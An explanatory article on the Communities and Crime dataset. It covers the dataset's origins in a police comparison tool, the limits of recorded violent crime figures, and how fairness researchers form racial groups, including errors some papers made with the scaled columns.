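# The Communities and Crime dataset: fairness research on predicted crime rates and the risks of using them to set police staffing

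## What the dataset contains and how it came to be used

Communities and Crime is a public dataset of cities and towns in the United States, with one row per community. Michael Redmond, a computer scientist at La Salle University, built it by joining the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments, and the crime counts that local police reported to the FBI for 1995. The usual task is to predict a community's violent crime rate from the other columns.

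Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether models treat groups of people unequally, have used the data since the early 2010s to test their methods. The UCI Machine Learning Repository page that hosts the file, *Communities and Crime* (2009), lists summary statistics in which the violent crime rate has a correlation of 0.63 with the black share of the population and −0.68 with the white share. (Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) A model that predicts these crime rates well will therefore tend to give higher predictions to communities with more black residents. If a government used the predictions to decide where to send police, that difference would affect the people who live there.

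### The columns and the two files

In July 2009, Redmond donated the dataset to the UCI repository, a free archive of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. The file has 1,994 rows and 128 columns. Redmond meant 122 of the columns as inputs for a model. Five more give the state, county code, community code, community name, and a number that assigns the community to one of ten batches for testing. The last column is the target. Redmond took the source data from ICPSR, a social-science archive at the University of Michigan, according to the description in Redmond (2009), *Communities and Crime*, on the data-sharing site OpenML.

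Redmond wanted people to be able to use the dataset to test algorithms that select or weight their own inputs, so he included almost anything with a plausible connection to crime. Most of the data comes from the census. Income columns include median household income, the share of households on public assistance, and separate per-person incomes for white, black, Native American, Asian, Hispanic and "other" residents. Family columns include the share of children who live with two parents and the share of adults who have divorced. Housing columns include median rent, the share of vacant homes with boarded-up windows and the share of occupied homes without a telephone. Several columns cover how many residents were born abroad, how recently they came and how many speak little English. Four columns give the percentages of residents who are black, white, Asian and Hispanic, and others cover age,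 schooling and work.

Another 23 columns describe the police and come from the Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS) survey. They include officers per 100,000 residents, the operating budget, the number of police cars, the share of officers in drug units and the racial make-up of the force. The survey went to departments with at least 100 officers and a random sample of smaller ones, so nearly all of these columns are blank for most communities.

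The target is a rate:

violent crime rate = 100,000 × (murders + rapes + robberies + assaults) ÷ population

The crime counts include only offences that police learned of and reported to the FBI, not all offences committed.

In March 2011 Redmond donated a second file to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011). In the 2009 file, now usually called the "normalised" version, Redmond had rescaled the numeric columns to run from 0 to 1, which hides the original dollar amounts, percentages and head counts. The curators released the version in original units after multiple requests, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, a survey of the data used in fairness research (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022).

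| | Normalised file | Unnormalised file |
|---|---|---|
| Donated | July 2009 | March 2011 |
| Communities | 1,994 | 2,215 |
| Columns | 128 | 147 |
| Predictive columns | 122 | 125 |
| Identifying columns | 5 | 4 |
| Crime measures | 1 | 18 |
| Units | 0 to 1 | original |

The three additional predictive columns are the state, which Redmond had earlier counted as an identifier, and two measures of spread, one for house values and one for rents. The 18 crime measures are the count and rate for each of eight offences (the four violent ones, burglary, larceny, car theft and arson) and total rates for violent and non-violent crime. Users of this file have to pick one of the 18 as the target and remove the rest from the inputs, because columns such as the murder and robbery rates contain much of the information the model is meant to predict.

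The smaller file has 1,994 rows because it leaves out 221 of the 2,215 communities in the larger file. Those 221 have no violent crime rate, mainly because of disputes in some states over how to count rapes. Papers that report 2,215 communities and papers that report 1,994 are therefore working from the same source. The dates also vary, with the repository's suggested citations giving 2002 for the file donated in 2009 and 2009 for the one donated in 2011.

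In the original units, the smallest community has 10,005 residents and the largest, New York City, has 7,322,564. The median is only 22,792, so half the communities are small towns and suburbs. Half have a population less than 3 per cent black, although the average is 9 per cent and the maximum is 97 per cent. The median violent crime rate is 374 per 100,000 residents, but a small number of communities with very high rates, up to 4,877, pull the mean up to 589. The communities are also spread unevenly across the country. Of the 2,215, nearly three in ten (652) are in California, New Jersey or Texas, while 46 are in New York State and none are in Hawaii, Montana or Nebraska.

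### A tool for matching police departments

Redmond assembled the data for software that would help police chiefs find other departments worth talking to, not for research on fairness. Redmond was developing the software with Alok Baveja, in partnership with the police departments of Camden, New Jersey, and Philadelphia. Their paper, *Can Information Technology Enable Police Departments to Think Strategically?*, starts by comparing police departments with businesses. A large company audits its failures and passes the lessons on to its other divisions, often across the world, but police departments rarely learn from each other in this way. Part of the difficulty is that a lesson from a very different city may not transfer and may even do harm. Cities that do resemble each other may be far apart, and their police may not know of the resemblance.

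The software condensed many separate factors into three dimensions: a community's environment, its law enforcement and its crime. A department could then search for matches in several ways. The "Find very similar" search returned communities close to its own on all three dimensions. For Camden, the top match was Hartford, Connecticut, which had a higher rate of drug arrests but less murder and violent crime. Baveja and Redmond suggested that Camden might learn from Hartford's drug enforcement. The "Find more effective" search returned places with a similar environment that had less crime with the same police resources. It matched Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, with New Bedford, Massachusetts, an early adopter of community policing.

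The "funding match" feature is the most relevant to police numbers. It searched for communities with a similar environment, more police resources and less crime, which a department could cite when asking the state or federal government for money. In Baveja and Redmond's example, the software matched Hawthorne, California, with Yonkers, New York. Yonkers had almost twice as many officers and almost twice the operating budget per resident, and its murder rate was 50 per cent lower and its violent crime rate 60 per cent lower. They wrote that Hawthorne could use this comparison to make a compelling case for more resources.

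The comparison is weak evidence about policing. Baveja and Redmond say only that "perhaps" the resources explain the lower crime. A worse problem is that the search looks for cities with both more police and less crime, so it can only return cities where the two go together. A third city with the same environment, twice the officers and just as much crime as Hawthorne would never appear in the results. A department can use the match to support its budget request, but cannot learn from it what extra officers would do.

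Redmond and Baveja published the full account of the software, by then called the Crime Similarity System, in *A data-driven software tool for enabling cooperative information sharing among police departments* (2002). The two partner departments gave favourable feedback, and in a test with human subjects the software supported users significantly better than a conventional database did. Both results concern whether people could find useful comparisons, which was the tool's purpose, rather than crime itself. That purpose also shaped the dataset's columns. Fabris and colleagues record that the curators chose the factors with the help of police officials and academics.

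Police resources were thus part of the project from the start. Baveja and Redmond describe the software as an aid to decision makers, not a replacement for them, and it neither assigned officers nor worked from predictions. Their performance index treats police resources as the input and the crime level as the output. Fairness researchers worry about the reverse, where a predicted crime level is used to set the number of officers. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017), Berk and colleagues write that if police departments allocate their units based on such a prediction, it should raise concern when the model works much better for violent communities that are mostly white than for violent communities that are mostly nonwhite. They were describing a hypothetical use to explain why errors on this dataset matter.

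### From yes-or-no labels to a predicted number

Two terms are needed to follow how the data moved into fairness research. Regression is the task of predicting a number, such as a crime rate or a salary. Classification is the task of predicting a category, such as whether a borrower will repay. A regression model is a function f that takes the columns x for a community and returns a predicted rate f(x). In the most common form of training, the computer adjusts f to make the average squared error over the n training communities small:

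(1/n) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the recorded rate in community i. Nothing in this formula refers to race. A protected attribute is the characteristic across which a researcher then checks the model for unequal treatment. In data on loan applicants it might be sex or age. In Communities and Crime the rows are places and not people, so the protected attribute is the racial composition of the community.

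Early fairness studies nonetheless used the data for classification, because the field's methods were built for it and the data could be adapted to fit. Researchers divided the communities into two groups by their black population and into two classes by their violent crime, then measured how much more often a classifier put one group in the high-crime class than the other. Le Quy and colleagues continued the practice in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). Following earlier work by Kearns and others, they label a community "high-crime" if its rescaled violent crime rate is above 0.7 and "low-crime" otherwise.

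Cutting the rescaled crime rate at 0.7 discards a good deal of information. According to the distribution that Redmond published with the normalised file, between 107 and 144 of the 1,994 communities (5 to 7 per cent) lie above 0.7. All the others get the same label, whether their rate is 0.02 or 0.69. The label is therefore close to useless for assessing how a model ranks communities or how far its predictions miss.

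The dataset entered fairness research in 2013, when researchers first studied linear regression under constraints that limit how much a given attribute, such as gender, influences the predictions. They needed data with a numeric target, and crime prediction was one of their two test problems. Fabris and colleagues later reviewed 558 articles on fairness from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021 and found Communities and Crime in 26 of them. Only three datasets were more common: Adult, which concerns personal income (118 articles), COMPAS, which concerns reoffending by criminal defendants (81), and German Credit (35). They gave Communities and Crime a short entry in an appendix, but documented the other three in detail and questioned their use as general benchmarks because of contrived tasks, noisy data, coding mistakes and age.

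Researchers still use the dataset largely because it is convenient. The target is a real number, and the race columns are explicit, so a researcher need not guess anybody's group from a name or an address. The file is free, under a licence that allows any use with credit to the source, and at 1.1 megabytes it is small enough for an ordinary laptop. The small size is also a drawback, because a handful of unusual towns can shift a result when there are few communities to test on. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026), a recent paper that uses the normalised file, leaves 397 communities for the final test in each experiment and repeats the whole procedure over five random splits.

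The shortage of other regression datasets probably matters as much. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Pessach and Shmueli, 2020) lists Communities and Crime as a common benchmark alongside datasets about whether a person earns over $50,000, gets a promotion, returns to hospital or passes the bar exam, which are all yes-or-no questions. Boston Housing, another small regression dataset, covers house prices in 506 areas and contains a column built on the assumption that racial self-segregation raises prices. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* recounts that users raised the problem in 2020 and that the maintainers of scikit-learn, one of the most popular Python libraries, later removed the data in version 1.2. Their documentation for *sklearn.datasets.load_boston* had strongly discouraged most uses of it. Communities and Crime also has race columns, but they are population percentages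 with no assumptions about prices or crime built into them.

Software packages now supply the data ready to load, which makes it an easy choice for new papers. The table of processed datasets in Holistic AI's *Datasets*, the documentation of a Python library for auditing models, has only one source of regression tasks, "US Crime", with race as the protected attribute. Student grades, although numeric, appear there as categories. SHAP, a Python package for explaining predictions, loads the unnormalised file. R users can get the dataset from fairml's *communities.and.crime* in a third size, 1,969 rows and 104 columns, because the maintainers followed an earlier paper's preparation steps and dropped 22 police columns in which more than 80 per cent of the values were missing. In *Fairness Datasets*, the developers of Fairness.jl, a Julia package, name the protected attributes of COMPAS (sex and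 race) and Adult (race and sex) but give only "....?" for Communities and Crime.

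## What the crime and police figures measure

The violent crime rate in Communities and Crime depends on decisions by victims, police officers and statisticians. A model trained on the data learns to predict recorded crime, and researchers use the same records to check whether the model errs more for one group than another. Mistakes in the records matter most for fairness research if they are larger, or in a different direction, in communities with more black residents.

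### From an offence to a rate

An assault enters the police figures only if someone reports it or an officer sees it. The best evidence on how often police learn of crimes comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which federal interviewers ask people aged 12 or older about crimes against them, whether or not the police knew. In 1995, the year of the dataset's crime counts, police learned of 42 per cent of violent crimes, according to *Reporting Crime to the Police, 1992–2000* (Hart and Rennison, 2003). The share was 52 per cent without simple assaults, which involve threats or minor injuries and which the dataset leaves out. The most common reasons victims gave for a crime going unreported were that the matter was private (20 per cent), that the harm was small (17 per cent) and that some other official already knew (14 per cent).

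Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, estimate that police learned of 48 per cent of all violent crimes and 60 per cent of serious ones in 2024, the latest year with such figures. These estimates are less reliable than earlier ones because the Bureau of Justice Statistics was testing a new questionnaire and gave the old one to only half the sample. The share of robberies that police learned of rose implausibly from 42 to 73 per cent in a year, while the share of rapes fell from 46 to 24 per cent. Asher, in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, thinks the smaller sample is the most likely explanation for the rise in the reporting of serious violence. The survey's response rate has also fallen, from at least 93 per cent of eligible households in the 1990s to 53 per cent in 2025, according to Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates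 from the NCVS, 2025*. Their estimates come from the new questionnaire, which is not comparable with the old one, and do not yet include the share of crimes reported to police.

Once the police know of the bottle attack, they decide whether to record it and under which heading. Under the summary system that most agencies used in 1995, an incident with several offences counted once, under the most serious. If the attacker had also taken the victim's wallet, the police would have recorded one robbery and no assault. Each month the agency sends its offence totals to the FBI, directly or through a state programme. Participation in the national programme is voluntary. Redmond dropped any community that did not appear in both the FBI and the census data.

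The gap between the crimes that victims say were reported to the police and the crimes the police record is not a usable estimate of national under-recording, and still less of under-recording in a single town. The two series do not cover the same people, since the police figures include crimes against businesses, young children and homeless people, whom the victim survey misses. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) shows that in 2020 the police recorded 3.8 serious violent crimes per 1,000 people, more than the 2.8 that victims said were reported. In 2024 the police recorded 3.7 per 1,000, and victims said 5.3 were reported.

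The last step is to divide the count by the number of residents. Redmond used the populations in the 1995 FBI data, so growth since the 1990 census does not distort the rate itself, but crimes against visitors do. In a town of 20,000 people with 80 violent crimes against residents, the rate is 400 per 100,000. If shoppers and commuters suffer another 20, the rate rises to 500, although no resident is in more danger. The census columns are also five years older than the crimes, and many people move in that time. In the average community, only 52 per cent of residents in 1990 had lived in the same house in 1985. A model may therefore relate a town's crime in 1995 to the characteristics of a population that had partly moved away.

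### Mostly a measure of assault

The target counts four offences equally, so the most common one contributes most to the total. The table shows the average rates from the UCI Machine Learning Repository alongside national rates from *Estimated number and rate (per 100,000 inhabitants) of offenses known to police* and the survey's estimates of the share of offences reported to police. The survey cannot cover murder because it relies on interviews with victims. Its rape category also includes other sexual assaults.

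| Offence | Dataset average, 1995 (per 100,000) | National rate, 1995 (per 100,000) | Reached police, 1995 | Reached police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 6 | 8 | – | – |
| Rape | 36 | 37 | 31% | 24% |
| Robbery | 163 | 221 | 55% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 378 | 418 | 54% | 69% |
| All violent crime in the target | 589 | 685 | 52% (without murder) | 60% (without murder) |

(The dataset averages are lower than the national rates mainly because a town of 10,000 counts for as much as New York. The four offences do not add up exactly to 589 because some communities lack a count for one of them.)

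Assault makes up 64 per cent of the average violent crime rate, and across communities the assault rate correlates at 0.95 with the total. A model that predicts "violent crime" in this dataset is therefore mostly predicting how many aggravated assaults the local police recorded.

Assault is the offence for which classification matters most. Simple assaults are far more common than aggravated ones, and the distinction depends on how badly the attacker hurt the victim and whether there was a weapon. Based on Hart and Rennison's figures for 2000, about 1.75 million simple assaults and 0.70 million aggravated assaults were reported to the police. At those proportions, a department that classed one in ten simple assaults as aggravated would raise its aggravated count by a quarter and its total violent crime rate by about 16 per cent. The one-in-ten rate is hypothetical. Because the dataset has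 no column for simple assault, a user could not tell such a department from one in a more violent town.

*Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) explains that statisticians often consider homicide figures the most accurate crime statistics, because police know of nearly every case. But murders make up only 1 per cent of the crimes counted in the target. The murder rate would also be a poor replacement for the target, because the median community had one murder in 1995 and a second would have doubled its rate.

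### Missing rates, missing police data and false zeros

Of the 221 communities without a violent crime rate, 208 lack a rape count and the other 13 lack an assault count. Many of the 208 are in Minnesota, Illinois and Michigan. At the time, the FBI counted only rapes of women by force, as the definition in the Arkansas Crime Information Center's *Rape in Arkansas 1995* shows, and state laws could define rape very differently. Michigan and Minnesota could not supply rape figures that met FBI guidelines in the early 1990s, according to the notes to the FBI's *Crime in the United States by Volume and Rate per 100,000 Inhabitants*. The FBI filled the gap in the state totals with estimates from national rates, but Redmond did not estimate the missing counts for individual towns.

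Rape accounts for about 6 per cent of the average violent crime rate, but missing rape counts exclude 208 communities, more than 9 per cent of the larger, unnormalised file. A researcher who did not need rape in the target could recover nearly all of them by adding up murder, robbery and assault from that file.

The police columns are missing far more data, with blanks for 1,675 of the 1,994 communities in the normalised file (84 per cent). The survey guaranteed a place only to departments with at least 100 officers. A town of median size would have about 45, based on the median staffing level among departments with data (196 officers per 100,000 people). The 319 communities with police data are therefore mostly large, and the dataset has very little information about police staffing in typical towns.

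The share of officers in drug units has no missing values, although the number of officers in those units is missing wherever the rest of the police data is. The median share is zero, almost certainly because someone entered zero for departments that the survey didn't reach. An algorithm would treat those zeros as real measurements of local policing, when they mostly indicate that the department was small.

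In the normalised file, Redmond set every value more than three standard deviations above the average to 1.00, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. For violent crime, that threshold is about 2,430 per 100,000 people, so a community at that level has the same value as one with twice the rate.

### The FBI's warning and the changes since 1995

In its 1996 volume, the FBI cautioned readers against ranking cities and counties by these figures, saying that rankings lead to "simplistic and/or incomplete analyses". A fuller version of this caution, the FBI's *Uniform Crime Reporting Statistics* (2011), lists 13 kinds of factors that make crime vary from place to place. They include the age of the population, commuting, poverty, climate, the strength of the police force, the emphasis that police put on particular kinds of enforcement, and how readily residents report crime.

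A model with 122 inputs is more than a simple ranking, because it takes account of poverty, age, density and divorce, all of which are on the FBI's list and affect how much crime happens. But the dataset does not measure residents' willingness to report crime or police priorities, which change the count without any change in crime. In the same document, the FBI names budgeting and resource allocation among the proper uses of the data. A police chief who plans shifts from the department's own counts is using the data as the FBI intended, but comparing one town's need for officers with another's is closer to the use the FBI warns against.

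Crime reporting has changed since. In 2013 the FBI widened its definition of rape to include victims of either sex and no longer require force, and the national rate went from 26.9 per 100,000 in 2012 to 36.5. In 2021 the National Incident-Based Reporting System replaced the summary system as the national standard. Agencies can now report up to ten offences for each incident, with the time, the weapon and details of the victims and offenders. Because of the transition, the FBI considers its 2021 estimates too incomplete to compare with other years. By 2025, agencies covering 89.5 per cent of the population were using the new system, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026).

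None of this changed Communities and Crime, which still contains the 1995 totals. Since 1995, the rate of recorded violence has fallen by more than half, to 327.6 per 100,000 people in 2025. Robbery fell from 221 to 49, while aggravated assault fell only from 418 to 238 and now makes up 73 per cent of the total. A newer dataset built in the same way would therefore depend even more on how police classify assaults.

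### Is serious violence recorded well enough?

Some critics of crime prediction object that police data show where officers went rather than where crime happened. The usual reply is that this applies to drug and public-order offences but much less to serious violence. A drug sale has no victim who calls the police, so the number of recorded sales depends heavily on how hard officers look for them. The FBI describes drug arrests as a demonstration of "police activity".

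For the offences in this dataset, the reply is largely right. Hart and Rennison found that police at the scene accounted for only 4 per cent of the serious violent crimes that came to police attention between 1992 and 2000. Victims, relatives, bystanders and other officials reported nearly all the rest. Police also learned of most of the severest attacks, including 90 per cent of those in which the victim was shot. Sending more officers to a neighbourhood should therefore raise the count of serious violence much less than the count of drug offences, which weakens one route to a feedback loop.

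But the reply covers only how police find out about a crime. Police never learned of nearly half of aggravated assaults in 1995, and an officer still had to classify the rest, so serious violence is not well recorded, though it is better recorded than drug crime.

### Which errors could follow race

The national survey suggests that police learn of a larger share of violence against black victims than against white victims. This is evidence against the idea that distrust of the police depresses reporting in black communities and makes the dataset understate violence there. Between 1992 and 2000, police learned of 58 per cent of serious violent crimes against black victims and 51 per cent of those against white victims. For aggravated assault, the shares were 61 and 54 per cent. In 2024, the shares for all violence were 51 per cent for black victims and 48 per cent for white and Hispanic victims,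 but the half-sized sample makes a three-point gap uninformative.

If these shares held everywhere, an all-black community would record about 14 per cent more serious violence than an all-white one with the same actual amount. This bias is small compared with the differences between communities in the data. A straight line calculated from the dataset's summary statistics rises from roughly 340 recorded violent crimes per 100,000 in a community with no black residents to about 1,700 in one that is half black. Correcting for the difference in reporting would lower the second figure by only about 110. The line describes an association, not a cause, and the correction assumes that victims have the same racial mix as residents. In Hispanic communities, the bias may run the other way for robbery, one of the crimes in the target, because police learned of 48 per cent of robberies of Hispanic victims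 and 58 per cent of other robberies.

The classification of assaults is a greater worry, because nobody can tell from these data how large any resulting bias is or which direction it takes. The dataset would overstate the racial difference if departments in cities with more black residents were quicker to call an assault aggravated, and understate it if they were slower. Visitors could also affect the difference if the towns that draw many workers and shoppers have a different racial make-up from the suburbs where those people live. The cap in the normalised file hides differences among the most violent communities, which tend to have more black residents, and so makes the largest gaps look smaller than they are.

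Chance explains much of the remaining error. A community with the median population and the median rate has about 85 violent crimes a year. If offences occur independently, that number would typically vary by about nine, or 11 per cent, from year to year, even if the underlying danger stayed the same. This variation limits how accurate any model can be, especially for small towns, but it does not raise or lower the rates of one racial group. The five-year gap between the census and the crime counts probably has a similar effect, except in towns whose racial make-up was changing quickly.

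Researchers could check for the most troubling of these errors with existing data. The unnormalised file has a robbery rate for all but one community, and classifying an offence as robbery depends less on an officer's judgement of the injury than classifying an assault does. If a model shows a similar racial disparity when it predicts robbery, the classification of assaults is unlikely to be the main cause of the disparity.

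## How researchers turn racial composition into groups

Communities and Crime gives race as percentages of each community's residents, but most fairness methods compare groups. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019), for example, presents algorithms for a protected attribute with only a few possible values, such as white and non-white. If every distinct percentage of black residents formed its own group, many groups would contain only a few communities and their averages would mean little. Researchers therefore choose a cut-off, and their choice determines which communities count as black and how large the racial gap in crime appears. In published papers, the black group ranges from 219 to 1,038 communities.

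### The groups in use

One common choice splits the communities roughly in half. *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning* (Komiyama and Shimao, 2017) followed the 2013 study that brought the data into fairness research, and put 970 communities in the group with a larger share of black residents and 1,024 in the group with a smaller share. On the normalised file's scale from 0 to 1, the average violent crime rate was 0.35 in the first group and 0.13 in the second, or very roughly 850 and 320 crimes per 100,000 people.

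Le Quy and colleagues, in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, set the threshold at 0.06 on the same scale and got groups of 1,038 and 956 communities. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) and *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) both have groups of 1,032 and 962. Ties may explain some of these small differences. The normalised file keeps only two decimal places, so dozens of communities can share the value 0.06, and all of them change groups if a researcher writes "at least" instead of "more than".

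Other papers try to single out communities with a black majority. Du, Wu and Tong (2021), in *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias*, label a community as protected if its population is more than 50 per cent African American, and count 219 such communities and 1,775 others. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, give the same rule, as does *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection* (2019). The smaller group in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* has 227 communities, supposedly those where black residents outnumber each of four other racial groups.

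Some researchers start from the white population instead. Agarwal and colleagues group communities by whether most residents are white, and *FairReweighing* (2025) uses the label "white dominant". *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) classifies each community as white or non-white according to its majority racial group.

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) splits each of four race columns at its median to form eight groups. The groups overlap because each community belongs to four of them, one for each column. Their names are also misleading. In the unnormalised file, the medians are 90 per cent white, 2.9 per cent black, 2.2 per cent Hispanic and 1.2 per cent Asian, so a "high-Asian" town may be 98 per cent non-Asian.

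A few methods don't use groups. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) keeps the black share of the population as a continuous number. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* describes each community with ten measures: four of race and ethnicity, four of age, the share born abroad and the share with limited English. Using this many measures can require a lot of computation. An older method that checks 18 values of each would need about 3.6 trillion grid points to cover all ten.

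| Source | Rule for forming groups | Communities in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Komiyama and Shimao | Larger or smaller black share | 970 and 1,024 |
| *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* | Black share split at 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale | 1,038 and 956 |
| *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* | Split by black share | 1,032 and 962 |
| Du and colleagues | More than 50% black, or not | 219 and 1,775 |
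| *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* | Black "percentage" above that of four other groups, or not | 227 and 1,767 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Majority white, or not | – |
| *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* | Four race columns, each split at its median | Eight overlapping groups, each about half the data |
| *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* | Ten continuous measures | No groups |

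The race columns overlap. The average white, black, Asian and Hispanic shares add up to 103.9 per cent because the census asks about Hispanic origin separately from race, so most Hispanic residents appear in two columns. A town can therefore be both majority white and majority Hispanic.

### What a scaled value of 0.5 means

Most of these papers use the normalised file, which rescales every column to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 does not mean 50 per cent. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, Redmond set values more than three standard deviations above a column's average to 1, and values more than three below it to 0, in every column, not just violent crime. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.) Values in between are spaced evenly. If a column's actual minimum or maximum lies inside those limits, the scale ends there instead.

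The averages and standard deviations in the unnormalised file make it possible to reverse the calculation. The black share averages 9.34 per cent with a standard deviation of 14.25, so the top of the scale is

9.34 + 3 × 14.25 ≈ 52 per cent

and the bottom is the true minimum, 0. A scaled value of 0.5 is therefore about 26 per cent black, and every community above 52 per cent black has the value 1, whether it is 53 per cent black or 97.

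For the white share, the limit of three standard deviations matters at the bottom of the scale. The average is 83.98 per cent and the standard deviation is 16.42, so the scale starts at 83.98 − 3 × 16.42 ≈ 35 per cent. It ends at the true maximum, 99.6 per cent, and its midpoint is 67 per cent.

| | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of residents at scaled 0 | 0% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
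| Share of residents at scaled 0.5 | 26% | 67% | 8% | 26% |
| Share of residents at scaled 1 | 52% | 99.6% | 16% | 52% |
| Scaled average implied by this arithmetic | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Scaled average that Redmond published | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The last two rows, included as a check, agree closely. Small differences are to be expected because extreme values were capped and the larger file contains 221 communities that the smaller one lacks. If Redmond had simply scaled each column from its minimum to its maximum, the averages would have been 0.10 for the black share and 0.84 for the white share, far from the published figures.

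A town that is 60 per cent white and 30 per cent black has a scaled black share of 0.58 and a scaled white share of 0.39. A researcher who defines "majority black" as a scaled black share above 0.5 will count this town as majority black. One who defines "majority white" as a scaled white share above 0.5 will leave it out, although most of its residents are white.

Comparing the scaled columns with each other leads to the same kind of error. In a town with only black and white residents, the scaled black share exceeds the scaled white share once black residents make up more than about 29 per cent of the population. The distortion is greater for the Asian column because its scale ends at 16 per cent. A town that is 70 per cent white and 10 per cent Asian has a scaled white share of 0.54 and a scaled Asian share of 0.62, so a program that picks the largest value would label the town Asian. The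 repository's documentation warns that the scaling does not preserve relationships between columns.

### Which papers the scaling may have affected

The clearest case is the group of 219 in Du and colleagues. Redmond's published statistics rule out 219 majority-black communities in the normalised file. A community that is 50 per cent black has a scaled value of about 0.96, so 219 of them would contribute at least 219 × 0.96² ≈ 202 to the sum of the squared values. But the sum for all 1,994 communities follows from the published average (0.18) and standard deviation (0.25):

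1,994 × (0.18² + 0.25²) ≈ 189

Rounding in the published figures could raise this to 198 at most, so the 219 communities must include many that are less than half black. The most likely explanation is that Du and colleagues applied the 0.5 cutoff to the scaled column and so selected communities more than about 26 per cent black. Only their code could confirm this.

Le Quy and colleagues certainly made the same mistake. They split the scaled columns at 0.5 to draw a diagram of how the columns relate, then described communities below 0.5 on one column as places where less than 50 per cent of children live with two parents. By the arithmetic above, 0.5 on that column corresponds to about 64 per cent.

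The scaling may also have affected other papers. If Steinberg and colleagues and *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection* applied their 50 per cent rules to the scaled column, the real threshold would be 26 per cent. The second paper came with its data, so anyone can check. If Agarwal and colleagues defined a white majority as a scaled value above 0.5, their non-white group includes towns that are up to 67 per cent white. *FairReweighing* may have the same problem, and *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* may have compared columns with different scales. In each case, the researchers may equally have converted the values first or used the original percentages.

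Splitting communities at the median is safe because scaling does not change their order, but the names given to the groups can mislead. The dividing line, a scaled value of 0.06, corresponds to a population that is about 3 per cent black. Le Quy and colleagues write that 115 of the 122 high-crime communities are "dominated by" black residents, but the figure shows only that those communities are more than about 3 per cent black. The overall average implies that black residents make up only about 16 to 19 per cent of the typical community in the upper half. *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the rule as a percentage "greater than 0.06". Taken literally, a town of median size would meet that rule with 14 black residents.

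A comparison between two algorithms is still valid if both use the same groups, even if the groups are mislabelled, but claims about majority-black communities and comparisons of the racial gap across papers are not. A mistaken cut-off at 26 per cent probably also makes the gap look smaller than it would be for true majorities. A straight-line fit of recorded crime against black share gives about 1,050 violent crimes per 100,000 people for a community that is 26 per cent black, and about 1,700 for one that is half black.

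### Two slips in the documentation

Berk and colleagues write that they formed their groups by comparing the percentage of black people in a community with the percentages of white, Native American, Asian and Hispanic people. They name the columns blackPerCap, whitePerCap, indianPerCap, AsianPerCap and HispPerCap for this comparison. But the UCI Machine Learning Repository defines blackPerCap as per capita income for African Americans, and defines the other four the same way for their groups, so none of them is a population share. The column for the black share of the population is racepctblack.

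It is unclear from the text what their code did. If it used the columns they name, the 227 communities are places where black incomes rank high on the scale compared with the incomes of other groups, and some may have hardly any black residents. The most common black share in the dataset is 0.24 per cent, or about 55 people in a town of median size, too few for their average income to be a good guide to the town. The code would also be comparing whitePerCap with blackPerCap, which the repository gives as its example of a meaningless comparison. If the mistake is only in the write-up and the code compared scaled population shares, the group contains many towns with white majorities. The code is least likely to have used true population shares, because 227 communities with more black than white residents are hard to reconcile with the published statistics, for the same reason as Du and colleagues'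 219.

The paper's results for this dataset therefore do not support conclusions about majority-black communities. Its results for the other five datasets do not depend on these columns.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) also includes income columns among its 18 protected attributes, which consist of four population shares, six "racial per-capita variables" and eight measures of language and immigration. Protecting the income of each racial group is defensible, but it is not the same as protecting racial composition. Eighteen attributes are also a lot for a dataset of 1,994 communities, since splitting each attribute in two would allow 262,144 combinations.

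The other mistake concerns the cut-off for "high-crime" communities. Le Quy and colleagues use a scaled crime rate of 0.7 and credit it to Kearns and others, who actually used the 70th percentile, which counts about 600 communities (30 per cent) as high-crime. Only 122 communities (6 per cent) exceed a scaled value of 0.7, which is a rate of about 1,700 per 100,000.

The change makes the task look far easier than it is. A model that labels every community low-crime is wrong 30 per cent of the time under the percentile rule but only 6 per cent of the time under the survey's rule. The change also leaves less evidence on fairness. Only seven of the 122 high-crime communities are in the survey's non-black group, so misclassifying one of them moves the error rate for those seven by 14 percentage points. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* keeps the 70th percentile, so its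 accuracy figures are not comparable with any that follow the survey.

Slips like these spread because researchers tend to copy the preparation of the data along with the data. Komiyama and Shimao follow the 2013 study, *Attainability and Optimality* follows a 2019 paper, and *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* uses the datasets on which the method it competes with was tested. Researchers have a good reason to do this, since a fair comparison requires testing the new and old methods on the same task, but an error in the first paper then becomes standard in later ones.

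### Places and people

Even with a correct cut-off, the groups consist of places rather than people. The dataset gives the racial make-up of each community's population and the total number of crimes, but not the race of victims, suspects or people the police had contact with.

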